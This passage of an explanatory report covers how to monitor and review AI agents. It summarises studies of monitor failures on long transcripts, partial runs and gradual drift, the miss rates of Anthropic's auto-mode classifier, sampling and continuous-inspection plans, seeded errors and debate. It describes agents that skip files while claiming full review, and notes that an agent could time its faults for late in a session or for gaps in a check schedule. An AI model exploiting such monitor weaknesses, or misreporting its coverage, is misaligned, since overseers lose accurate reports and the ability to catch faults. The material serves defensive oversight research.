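LLM judges also show the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and found that the sub-scores a model gave in one response were more strongly correlated than the quality of the writing explained. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. A like-for-like comparison found no credible evidence that the models showed a stronger halo effect than trained human graders. Separate calls might also help when reviewing agents, with one call used to check whether a command was correct and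 another to check whether the agent had permission to run it.

### Monitors and long transcripts

Judges in these experiments mostly read short items. A monitor may have to read the record of a whole day's work, and the evidence on how well monitors perform on long records is mixed.

In a May 2026 experiment, researchers asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether a coding agent had done something harmful in transcripts where it had. The models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often when the same transcripts came after 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work.

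*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. In its test, an agent reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends and then pays them. Each harmful run had a harmless twin that differed only in the violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. Seven Claude models rated how suspicious each run was, from 1 to 5. On short runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the harmful twin a clearly higher score. Beyond 50,000 tokens the gap almost disappeared, and on runs longer than 30,000 tokens monitors sometimes gave the harmless twin the higher score.

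| | Coding experiment | Payment experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Three frontier models from early 2026 | Seven Claude models, from 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Longest transcripts | More than 800,000 tokens | A little over 50,000 tokens |
| Added material | Harmless coding sessions | Extra searches of emails and files |
| Monitor's answer | Yes or no | Suspicion from 1 to 5 |
| Effect of length | More harmful actions missed | Harmless runs as suspicious as harmful ones |

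The added material may explain part of the disagreement. In most of the longest payment runs, more than half the text came from the extra searches, which also changed the mix of tools the agent used. An agent that keeps searching files when its job is to pay a few debts looks a little odd, even though the monitor's instructions said that reading available information was never suspicious. Harmless coding sessions, by contrast, look like a coding agent's normal work.

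The answer format also affects the results. A monitor that loses track of a long transcript has to give some default answer. That default is "no" on a yes-or-no question with very few false alarms, but it can be a 3 or 4 on a five-point suspicion scale. The same failure could then look like too much trust in one experiment and too much suspicion in the other.

Yang and colleagues got much better results by splitting the work between two models. One read the whole transcript and wrote a neutral list of relevant facts, such as who received each payment, and the other judged only the list. With this method, the gap between harmful and harmless twins was more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest runs. The comparison favours the method, because the first model received instructions tailored to each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only a general request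 to look for suspicious behaviour. A real reviewer would not know in advance which kind to expect.

### Trust or difficulty

In the payment experiment, the monitors' suspicion of harmless runs went up, which suggests that they had difficulty with long text. More trust in the agent would have made them slower to flag anything.

The coding experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers kept false alarms on harmless transcripts below 2% but did not measure them precisely, so nobody can tell whether the monitors also became slower to flag. Still, other details suggest difficulty more than trust:

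- Harmless text placed after the harmful action also reduced detection, and trust earned beforehand would not explain that. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after, a model that answered without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases.
- Obvious harmful actions were hardest to find in the middle of a transcript, not at the end, where the clean record before them was longest.
- The models could spot an obvious harmful action if the transcript stopped right after it, despite the long clean start.

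Putting clean text before subtler actions, however, was enough to make the monitors miss more of them. Either trust or the length of the text could explain this. An experimenter could test which by replacing the harmless coding work with equally long sessions full of visible mistakes. If trust were the cause, the monitors should catch more of the actions again, but if length were the cause, they should miss as many as before.

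The distinction hardly matters to someone defending against a strategic agent, because an agent that knows about this weakness could wait until late in a long session to misbehave. Reminding the monitor of its task after every action helped it catch obvious cases, but not subtle ones with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Checking repeatedly during the run, rather than only once at the end, helped more generally.

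### Judging a run before it ends

A transcript that stops right after a fault is easy to judge only when the fault is obvious. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 596 agent runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacked the agent and any danger came from its own mistakes. In one run, the agent looked up three hotel addresses, received an error message for the third, and reported an address for it anyway. Models judged complete runs, then partial runs that stopped just after the first risky action.

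The partial runs come close to the case of a checked prefix with a fault right behind it. The best model scored 80.3 on complete runs, and no model scored above 64.4 on partial ones. These are averages of two F1 scores, one for safe runs and one for unsafe runs, and they are not strictly comparable because the two tests contained different proportions of safe runs. Miss rates do not have that problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the published figures imply these:

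| | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 12.5% | 24% |
| Partial runs | 60% | 6.5% |

The model missed far more when the run stopped at the risky step, and it also raised fewer false alarms. It had become more lenient overall, as a trusting reviewer would. But a careful reviewer without any trust might also be more lenient, because a partial run contains only one risky step and no aftermath, while a complete run can contain up to three risky steps and their consequences. Isolating carry-over would have required showing the model the same risky action after a clean start and after a messy one.

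Catching such mistakes early is valuable because somebody can still stop the agent. The low scores on partial runs suggest that a monitor that looks good at reviewing finished work may do much worse as a live safeguard. Wang and colleagues judged recorded runs and did not test whether a live monitor could prevent the damage.

Even on complete runs, locating the fault was much harder than detecting it. The best model scored around 60 at finding risky steps, with three steps of leeway on either side, while people trained on the same guidelines scored about 90.

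### When every step looks fine

In the hotel example, one particular step was wrong, but an agent can also leave its task gradually, through steps that are each reasonable given the one before. For example, the database agent might correct some misspelt names, then merge customers who look like duplicates, then remove some it considers inactive. A reviewer who compares each step with the previous one may approve them all, but one who checks them against the original request, which was to move the records, would object at the first correction.

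He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested both kinds of comparison on runs in which the agent used only ordinary tools but drifted from its task. They tried nine measures of whether a single step looked wrong, each with three models. The best combination had a 73% chance of ranking a drifting example as more suspicious than a normal one, where guessing would give 50%. Then they had models score whole runs on whether the agent had stayed within its role, kept to its goal and relied on evidence it actually had. The chance of ranking a drifting run as more suspicious than a normal one rose to 97–99%.

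Their live monitor begins by listing what the task requires. After each step, a language model fills in a structured form about the step, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a deviation score *u*, which is zero if nothing is amiss. The monitor then keeps a running total *s*:

*s*ₜ = *γs*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes old deviations fade. If *γ* were 0.9, for example, a single deviation of 0.2 would raise the total from zero to only 0.2, but ten in a row would raise it to 1.3. A clean step adds nothing and shrinks the existing total. Since the total can't fall below zero, ten perfect steps earn an agent no credit toward the eleventh. The formula therefore carries suspicion forward but not trust, though trust could still enter through the language model, which reads the earlier steps when it fills in the form.

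With its two larger models, the monitor scored above 93 out of 100 for detecting drift in each of three fields, and it raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of normal runs. But He and colleagues built the test runs themselves and chose kinds of drift that match their three questions. The runs were also short, averaging about eight steps.

The monitor did much worse with agents that only appeared to be finishing the job, for instance by "verifying" results without settling anything or by continuing after the task was done. Its median score on these cases was 18. It did well only where the environment made completion visible, as on a computer desktop, and poorly in tasks that were mostly reading and reasoning. Showing an ordinary LLM judge three steps or the full run, instead of one step, hardly helped with these cases, since seeing more steps is of limited use to a judge that does not know what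 the finished task should look like.

### Reviews that skip files

A person who delegates a review to an AI may unknowingly rely on work that was checked only in its early part. A study by Wang and colleagues of the faults in 95 failed agent runs cites an experiment by Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents had to review a set of files. The agents skipped some of the files in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap, so just over half of all runs had an undisclosed gap in the review.

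This is a failure of reporting more than of trust, since nothing suggests that the agents skipped files because the earlier ones were good. But it gives a false record to anyone who relies on the report. If an AI reviewer reads ten steps of the database transfer and reports that all 40 are fine, a manager will accept 30 unread steps without knowing it, even if they would never do so knowingly. The software that runs the reviewer can log which files or steps the reviewer opened, and that log is better evidence of coverage than the reviewer's summary.

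Agents can also open everything and still let mistakes through. In 19 of the 95 failed runs, an agent explicitly acknowledged evidence against its mistake but carried on unchanged. One verifying agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Faults that look plausible are especially likely to get through. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit error from a faulty tool in 91% of trials, but a believable wrong value in only 59%.

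### A classifier that sees less

Anthropic limits what can influence one of its monitors by giving it less information. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve the agent's commands, so the user doesn't have to. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' results.

Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user has already agreed. It withholds the results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. But when Anthropic added the explanations and results back in, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions.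 When shown the commands alone, the classifier had the fewest misses but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives an instant yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about commands the first has flagged.

| | Ordinary commands blocked | Real cases of overstepping missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
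|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every command.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. This is the clearest case in any of these studies of an earlier approval making a later one more likely, although the classifier carried forward the user's permission rather than a judgement that the agent was reliable. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix the problem, but found no version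 that did more good than harm.

Hiding the agent's explanations therefore removes only one source of misplaced trust, because the classifier still reads the earlier messages and commands. Its published error rates do not separate early commands in a session from later ones, so they can't show whether the classifier, like Anthropic's human testers, becomes more lenient over time. Giving it the same dangerous command near the start and near the end of otherwise identical sessions would test this.

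Some of the surrounding rules are designed to carry suspicion forward. Three blocked commands in a row, or 20 in a session, stop the agent and bring in a person. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks the instruction before it goes out, because a monitor watching only the second agent would see it as a request from the user. The classifier then checks the second agent's full record before the results come back, in case something that agent read led it away from its task.

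In the database transfer, the classifier would probably not catch the rule at step 27, because it checks whether the agent has permission, not whether the work is right, and it does not check edits to files inside the project folder. It is designed to stop commands like the backup deletion at step 35, unless the user had agreed to a similar deletion earlier in the session.

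## Which sampling designs catch late errors

If a reviewer has time to read only ten of the 40 steps in the database transfer, choosing them at random gives a one in four chance of including the rule at step 27. A reviewer who reads the first ten will always miss it.

### Ten checks for 40 steps

The chance of finding a fault depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose *d* of the 40 steps are faulty, and the reviewer reads *n* steps at random and recognises every fault in them. The chance that the reviewer finds nothing is

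C(40 − *d*, *n*) / C(40, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three faults and ten checks, this is (30 × 29 × 28)/(40 × 39 × 38), or 41%, so the reviewer finds at least one fault 59% of the time.

| Faulty steps | Chance that ten random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38 |
| 3 | 59% | 25 |
| 8 | 92% | 12 |

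Random checks are good at revealing a careless agent, but finding a single mistake takes almost a full reading. Pan makes a similar point about batches of code changes. The sample tests the process that produced the batch, so if three changes in a sample of 50 are faulty, someone should review the rest of the batch, not just fix those three.

For a given share of faulty steps, the length of the run has little effect on the chance that random checks find a fault. If 10% of steps are faulty, ten random checks find at least one fault 70% of the time in a 40-step run and 65% of the time in a 4,000-step run. But if the 4,000-step run contains only one fault, ten checks will almost certainly miss it.

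Reviewers can do slightly better by spreading their checks out, which helps when one misunderstanding spoils several neighbouring steps. Checking one random step from each block of four still finds a single fault 25% of the time, but it finds at least one of three consecutive faults between 63% and 75% of the time, compared with 59% for ten steps drawn at random without blocks. Checking exactly every fourth step would raise that to 75% in every case, but an agent that learned of one check could predict all the others.

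Reviewers also miss some faults in steps they read. If they miss 30%, as in the invented carry-over example, the chance of catching a single fault with ten random checks drops from 25% to 17.5%.

### More checks where mistakes cost more

Equal chances make little sense when some steps could do far more damage than others. Suppose two late steps, one of them the deletion of the backup at step 35, would each do ten times as much harm as any other step if they went wrong. If a step would do harm *h* and the reviewer checks it with probability *q*, a bad step there does an expected (1 − *q*)*h* of undetected harm. A reviewer who worries that the agent might choose its moment should make this figure the same everywhere, so that no step is a better target than another. Calling the common value *c*,

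*q* = 1 − *c*/*h*

With ten checks in total and an ordinary step's harm set at 1,

2(1 − *c*/10) + 38(1 − *c*) = 10

which gives *c* = 0.785. The reviewer should then check each of the two dangerous steps about 92% of the time and each of the others about 21% of the time.

| How the reviewer picks ten steps | Finds the rule at step 27 | Finds a bad deletion at step 35 | Largest expected harm from one bad step |
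|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 10 | Never | Never | 10 |
| Ten at random | 25% | 25% | 7.5 |
| The ten that look riskiest | Only if it looks risky | Always | 1 |
| Weighted by harm | 21% | 92% | 0.79 |

A simpler version works almost as well. The reviewer always reads the two dangerous steps and draws eight of the other 38 at random, and the largest expected harm is 0.79. With both versions, the reviewer becomes slightly less likely to find the rule at step 27, because nobody had marked that step as dangerous.

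If errors are accidental, the reviewer can read the ten steps with the highest expected harm, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause.

The reviewer must also decide how long to spend on each step. *Counting the Bandages* applies Koopman's search theory, in which the chance of not yet having found something decays exponentially with time spent looking. The best plan is to skip places where the target is unlikely to be and search the rest until the target is equally likely to remain in each. If some errors do more harm than others, the reviewer should instead equalise the expected harm remaining in each step they read. Suppose a fault takes two minutes to find on average. A step with ten times the expected harm of another then deserves about 4.6 more minutes (2 × ln 10), assuming both are worth reading.

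### Lighter checking that never stops

In 1943 Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone System published a plan for factory lines that reduces inspection after a run of faultless items but never ends it. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Labs paper, describes how the plan works. The inspector examines every item until a set number in a row, *i*, have passed, then examines only a randomly chosen fraction *f* of items, and returns to full inspection on finding a fault.

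Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the long-run results for items that are independently faulty with a steady probability *p*. On average, full inspection lasts for (1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)^*i*) items and light inspection for 1/(*fp*) items. The share of all items that the inspector examines is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

If the inspector replaces every faulty item found with a good one, a share *p*(1 − *F*) of the output is still faulty. With *i* = 50, *f* = 0.1 and a fault rate *p* of 2%, each period of full inspection lasts 87 items on average, and each period of light inspection lasts 500. The inspector therefore examines a share *F* of about 23% of items, so 1.5% of the output remains faulty.

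| Fault rate | Share inspected | Output still faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

The output is worst when the fault rate is about 4%. At higher rates the inspector rarely sees 50 good items in a row, so full inspection hardly ever ends.

These figures assume steady quality. If the fault rate instead jumps from 2% to 20% just after the inspector switches to light checking, each item has a 2% chance of being both faulty and inspected. There is then a 36% chance that the inspector finds no fault in the next 50 items. On average, nine faulty items get through before the inspector finds one. This average, (1 − *f*)/*f*, does not depend on the new fault rate. A manager who cannot tolerate nine failures needs a higher *f*, however long the clean run was.

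Dodge's plan suits a stream of jobs better than a single short one, because restarting full checking with every job uses most of the reviewer's time on the opening steps. If the reviewer of the database transfer checked steps 1 to 10, found no errors, and then checked each later step with a 10% probability, they would make about 13 checks in total and have a 10% chance of checking step 27. Checking 13 steps drawn at random from all 40 would give them about a one in three chance of checking it.

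### A supplier who knows the plan

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits faulty output when quality is not steady, although the limit is different. According to Hryniewicz, it is

(1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*)

In the example's worst case, the supplier can tell which phase the inspector is in. It delivers 50 perfect items to end full inspection, then only faulty ones until the inspector catches one, which on average is the tenth. Nine of every 60 items are therefore faulty and get through, or 15%, compared with about 2.2% when quality is steady.

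Hryniewicz notes that critics find this case unrealistic because it takes an "evil demon" to bring it about. It is easier to imagine with an AI agent that behaves well only when it expects checks. Even then, the plan limits the damage, while stopping all checks after a clean start does not. The reviewer should keep secret when full checking ends, so that the agent can't time its faults this way.

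Some plans let a clean record build up much more credit. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes one in which the inspector examines one item from each group and counts the faults. Full inspection begins when the count reaches a threshold of *h* + *sn*, where *n* is the number of items inspected so far and *h* and *s* are constants. With *h* = 2 and *s* = 0.02, three faults at the start trigger full inspection, but after 1,000 clean checks it takes more than 20. If the fault rate then jumped to 20% and the inspector examined one item in ten, about 220 faulty items would get through before full inspection began. Girshick's remedy is to restart the count whenever it falls a set distance below the threshold, which caps the credit a supplier can build up.

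Girshick also considered a plan in which an inspector samples each batch from beginning to end and, after finding enough faults, inspects everything left in the batch. An adversary could make output quality vary most by letting the fault rate rise through the batch, because little would be left to inspect by the time the inspector had found enough faults. Drawing the sample at random from the whole batch prevents this. A reviewer of AI work could likewise read the sampled steps in random order.

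A fault found by sampling can also prompt the inspector to look back. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) includes a modified plan in which the inspector returns to full inspection after such a fault and also examines the rest of the group that the faulty item came from. In the database transfer, a fault at step 28 would lead the reviewer to read the steps around it, including the rule at step 27.

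### Random or scheduled checks

A reviewer who checks an agent repeatedly must also decide whether to announce the checks. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm at some cost. The firm's quality changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely, and inspection results determine the firm's reputation and therefore its profits. If the firm knows the inspection dates, its incentive to work hard is strong just before each inspection and weak just after.

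If the regulator cares only about keeping the firm working, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If it mainly wants information, for instance to find a safety hazard before it causes an accident, scheduled inspections are better. Quality changes slowly, so a random inspection soon after the last one would reveal little new.

When both aims matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the others in a pool for random inspection.

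A holiday from inspection closely resembles trusting an agent after a clean start. But a firm in this model has a reason to keep working during its holiday, because its current effort affects the quality that the next inspection will find. An AI agent has a similar reason only if a later check can expose what it did in the meantime. If step 27 lost some customers, a reviewer who read only step 30 would miss the error, but could catch it by comparing the two databases at that point.

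In theory, when every inspection exposes all past shirking, predictable checks can keep an agent working with less inspection than random checks if the project aims at a breakthrough. Shirking delays the breakthrough, so the project is more likely to still be running when the inspector arrives. Maintenance work needs less inspection if checks are random, because shirking may cause a breakdown before a distant inspection date, which makes that inspection less of a threat. Moving customer records without losing any is closer to maintenance.

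### Checking the checkers

Reviewers can also save effort by reviewing carelessly. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this problem in classes where students grade each other's essays. One solution is to reward graders for agreeing with each other, but they can agree without reading the essays carefully if they all rely on something easy to see, such as length or the number of grammatical mistakes.

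Gao and colleagues compare this with a simpler scheme. A teaching assistant regrades each essay with probability *p* and rewards the student grader for agreeing. If there is no regrade, the grader gets a fixed reward. Careful grading is then the best choice, whatever the other students do, as long as

*p* ≥ cost of careful grading / extra reward it earns on a regraded essay

If careful grading takes a student effort worth one mark and earns five more marks than careless grading when the assistant regrades the essay, a 20% chance of a regrade is enough to make up for the effort. Gao and colleagues prove that rewarding students for agreement when their grading isn't checked this way doesn't reduce the number of regrades needed to make honest grading the most rewarding outcome for everyone. Their proof covers all the agreement schemes of this general type that they knew of.

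*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) lets the chance of a regrade depend on the grade a student gives, an idea that Gao and colleagues left open. An overseer of AI reviewers could similarly recheck approvals more often than rejections, since a mistaken approval lets a fault through.

The result is a reason to be cautious about replacing trusted checks with agreement between AI reviewers. A tidy opening is easy to notice, so three models could all approve a run because it started well. Training the models to agree with each other might encourage this habit. Checking a random sample of approvals against a careful human reading would discourage it, but only if the results affected the models' training or which reviewers the company kept.

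### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Airports use seeded errors to keep baggage screeners alert. Screening machines add stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags, a method called *threat image projection*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

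The best recent evidence that seeded searches improve detection comes from the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, adding 50 seeded searches with feedback to 150 real ones raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, which cut misses by about a quarter. The students did a third more searches, and false alarms did not significantly increase.

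The improvement did not extend to targets that the researchers never seeded. In another experiment, students searched for both T and O, but some saw seeds of only one letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggests this happened because seeds drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the seeded target, but did not make them examine more of the display. A reviewer who regularly finds planted typing errors in commands may therefore be no better at noticing a valid rule that drops customers.

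Seeding also takes time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Seeding may still be useful, but a company that can afford a second reviewer may not need it.

It is hard to plant errors that test a reviewer well. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each, using a list of 62 types. Their errors were too basic at first, and AI models caught them immediately. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a careful reviewer would notice that something important was missing. Different models tended to catch different errors, which is a reason to use several. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss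 only 9%, but if they tend to miss the same faults, the figure could be as high as 30%.

Seeds also measure how often reviewers miss faults, which ordinary review can't do because nobody knows about the faults that got through. It takes about 80 seeds to estimate a miss rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points. If the company placed half of them early in long runs and half late, it could see whether its reviewers become less careful as they go. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the results apply only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

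A planted fault should appear only in the copy of the record that the reviewer reads, just as an airport's fake bomb appears only on a screen. Planting a fault in a real database transfer could lose real customers. The software should reveal the planted fault before anyone acts on the review.

### Who decides how much to check

*Counting the Bandages* tested what an AI reviewer catches on a fixed budget. Each brief it reviewed contained nine figures from company accounts, one of them wrong, and the reviewer could look up lines in the original accounts. The test used 25 faulty briefs at each budget.

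| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

A single random lookup would have found the wrong figure 15% of the time, so the reviewer seems to have had some idea where to look. The estimates are rough because each is based on only 25 briefs. Still, only checking every line caught all the errors, much as finding a single fault in the 40-step transfer requires nearly 40 checks.

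The experiment also tested a reviewer that could choose how much to check. In 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught every wrong figure when it had the correct rate. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false rate made the reviewer check less, but it still corrected the figure every time it opened a line that exposed an error.

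A warning to treat the record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. The model was given this record as a number rather than building it up by approving earlier steps, so the test does not measure carry-over directly. But it suggests a simple safeguard, which is to have a program choose which steps to check and require a verdict on each one.

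AI checks can also be very cheap. All 540 sessions in the experiment would have cost $9.27 at list price, about two cents each. A model can check every line of a short document against a reliable source, so sampling may be unnecessary in those cases. People's time is much scarcer, and they are still needed where no such source exists.

### Fresh reviewers and hidden verdicts

A reviewer who has not seen the early steps cannot carry trust over from them. For AI judges, Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item, and cites a study by Hankache and colleagues in which accuracy fell by as much as 73% when models judged items after earlier material rather than alone. If developers must put many items through one conversation to save money, Temkit advises mixing items likely to pass with items likely to fail. This is a weak substitute, because even an equal mix of earlier verdicts shifted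 the models' answers in Temkit's test.

Reviewing steps in separate conversations uses more tokens because each conversation must repeat the background. If the background takes 5,000 tokens and each step takes 500, reviewing all 40 steps in one conversation uses 25,000 tokens. Reviewing each step in its own conversation uses 220,000, and reviewing only ten sampled steps this way uses 55,000.

Splitting the steps among human reviewers takes more time in total, because each reviewer has to understand the transfer first. If that takes 20 minutes and checking a step takes two, one person can review ten steps in 40 minutes, while ten people reviewing one step each would need 220 minutes in total. Two people, one checking the early steps and the other the late ones, would need an hour in total, and the person checking the late steps would not have already passed the early ones.

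Fresh reviewers also lack context they may need, such as the fact that some customers have no phone number. They should get the original request, a description of both databases and the results of any earlier steps that the rule relies on. A program should copy this material from the record, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake, for example by describing customers without phone numbers as test entries. Working out which earlier results matter takes effort, and if the program leaves one out, the reviewer may reject a sound step or accept a faulty one.

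At least one reviewer should also compare the final result with the original request, since separate checks of each step can miss gradual drift.

Hiding earlier verdicts is easier than replacing the reviewer. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 corrected twice as many of a classifier's real mistakes when it could not see the original verdict. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study of AI code reviewers by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which removing misleading background information restored detection, but warnings about it did not. However, hiding the first reviewer's verdict also hides that reviewer's useful doubts from the second. The software can show those doubts after the second reviewer records a verdict, then let that reviewer add objections but require a reason for withdrawing any.

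### Checking before the damage

The detection figures so far ignore when the reviewer finds the fault. A reviewer who checks after step 40 may find the rule at step 27, but step 35 will already have deleted the backup. A better design stops the agent before step 35 and samples from the 34 steps already taken. Ten random checks at that point have a 29% chance of including step 27. Counting the customers in both databases would certainly expose the missing ones and take less time than reading ten steps.

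Reviewing a run at several points also gives an AI monitor more than one chance to notice a fault while it is recent, which helped in the long-transcript experiment described earlier. But a monitor that rereads the whole record after each of 40 steps reads 820 steps (1 + 2 + … + 40), compared with 40 for one review at the end. Stopping to reread only every ten steps reduces this to 100. The company could add a stop before any step that deletes or overwrites data, and a few more at random so that the agent can't predict them all.

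Each stop for a check delays the work, and a person who has to approve too many steps will start approving them without thinking. So it makes sense to have software do the frequent checks and a person review only the irreversible steps.

### Letting an opponent choose the step

If one step in a 40-step run is faulty, checking one step at random lands on it only 2.5% of the time. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and one check can cover the whole run. One system commits to a record of all 40 steps and defends the result. The other searches the record and names a step it believes is wrong. The judge, who may be a person, examines only that step and declares a winner. If the opponent finds the fault at step 27 90% of the time and the judge misses 30% of faults, the debate catches it 63% of the time with one human check.

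If the record is too long for the judge to follow, the two systems can first narrow their disagreement. The defender states what the database should contain halfway through, and the opponent says whether the fault lies before or after that point. Halving the remaining steps each time isolates one step out of 40 in at most six rounds.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) formalised this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They proved that, for suitable tasks, the number of human judgments can stay constant however long the computation is, and that the honest side does not need vastly more computing power than the task requires.

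Random checks can also catch errors in a long argument without an opponent, if the argument contains enough redundancy. In the early 1990s, computer scientists showed how to rewrite mathematical proofs so that any attempt to prove a false statement contains errors in many places. If half of the possible checks would expose an error, ten random checks would all miss it about one time in a thousand. But the method requires steps that a computer can verify by formal rules, so it can't settle whether the company wanted to keep customers without phone numbers.

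Debate can handle human judgments of that kind, but only if the opponent can find the fault and gains from exposing it. Two copies of one model might share a blind spot or cooperate against the judge. The judge must also be able to decide a single step correctly, which again raises the problem of how much context to provide.

A dishonest debater may also split a false claim into many plausible parts, so that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't say which part. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent gives a probability for each part instead of having to identify the false one. It works only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those probabilities.

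The rules must also let the opponent object to an omission. The agent never compared the two databases before deleting the backup, and an opponent that could only name a faulty step might have no step to object to.
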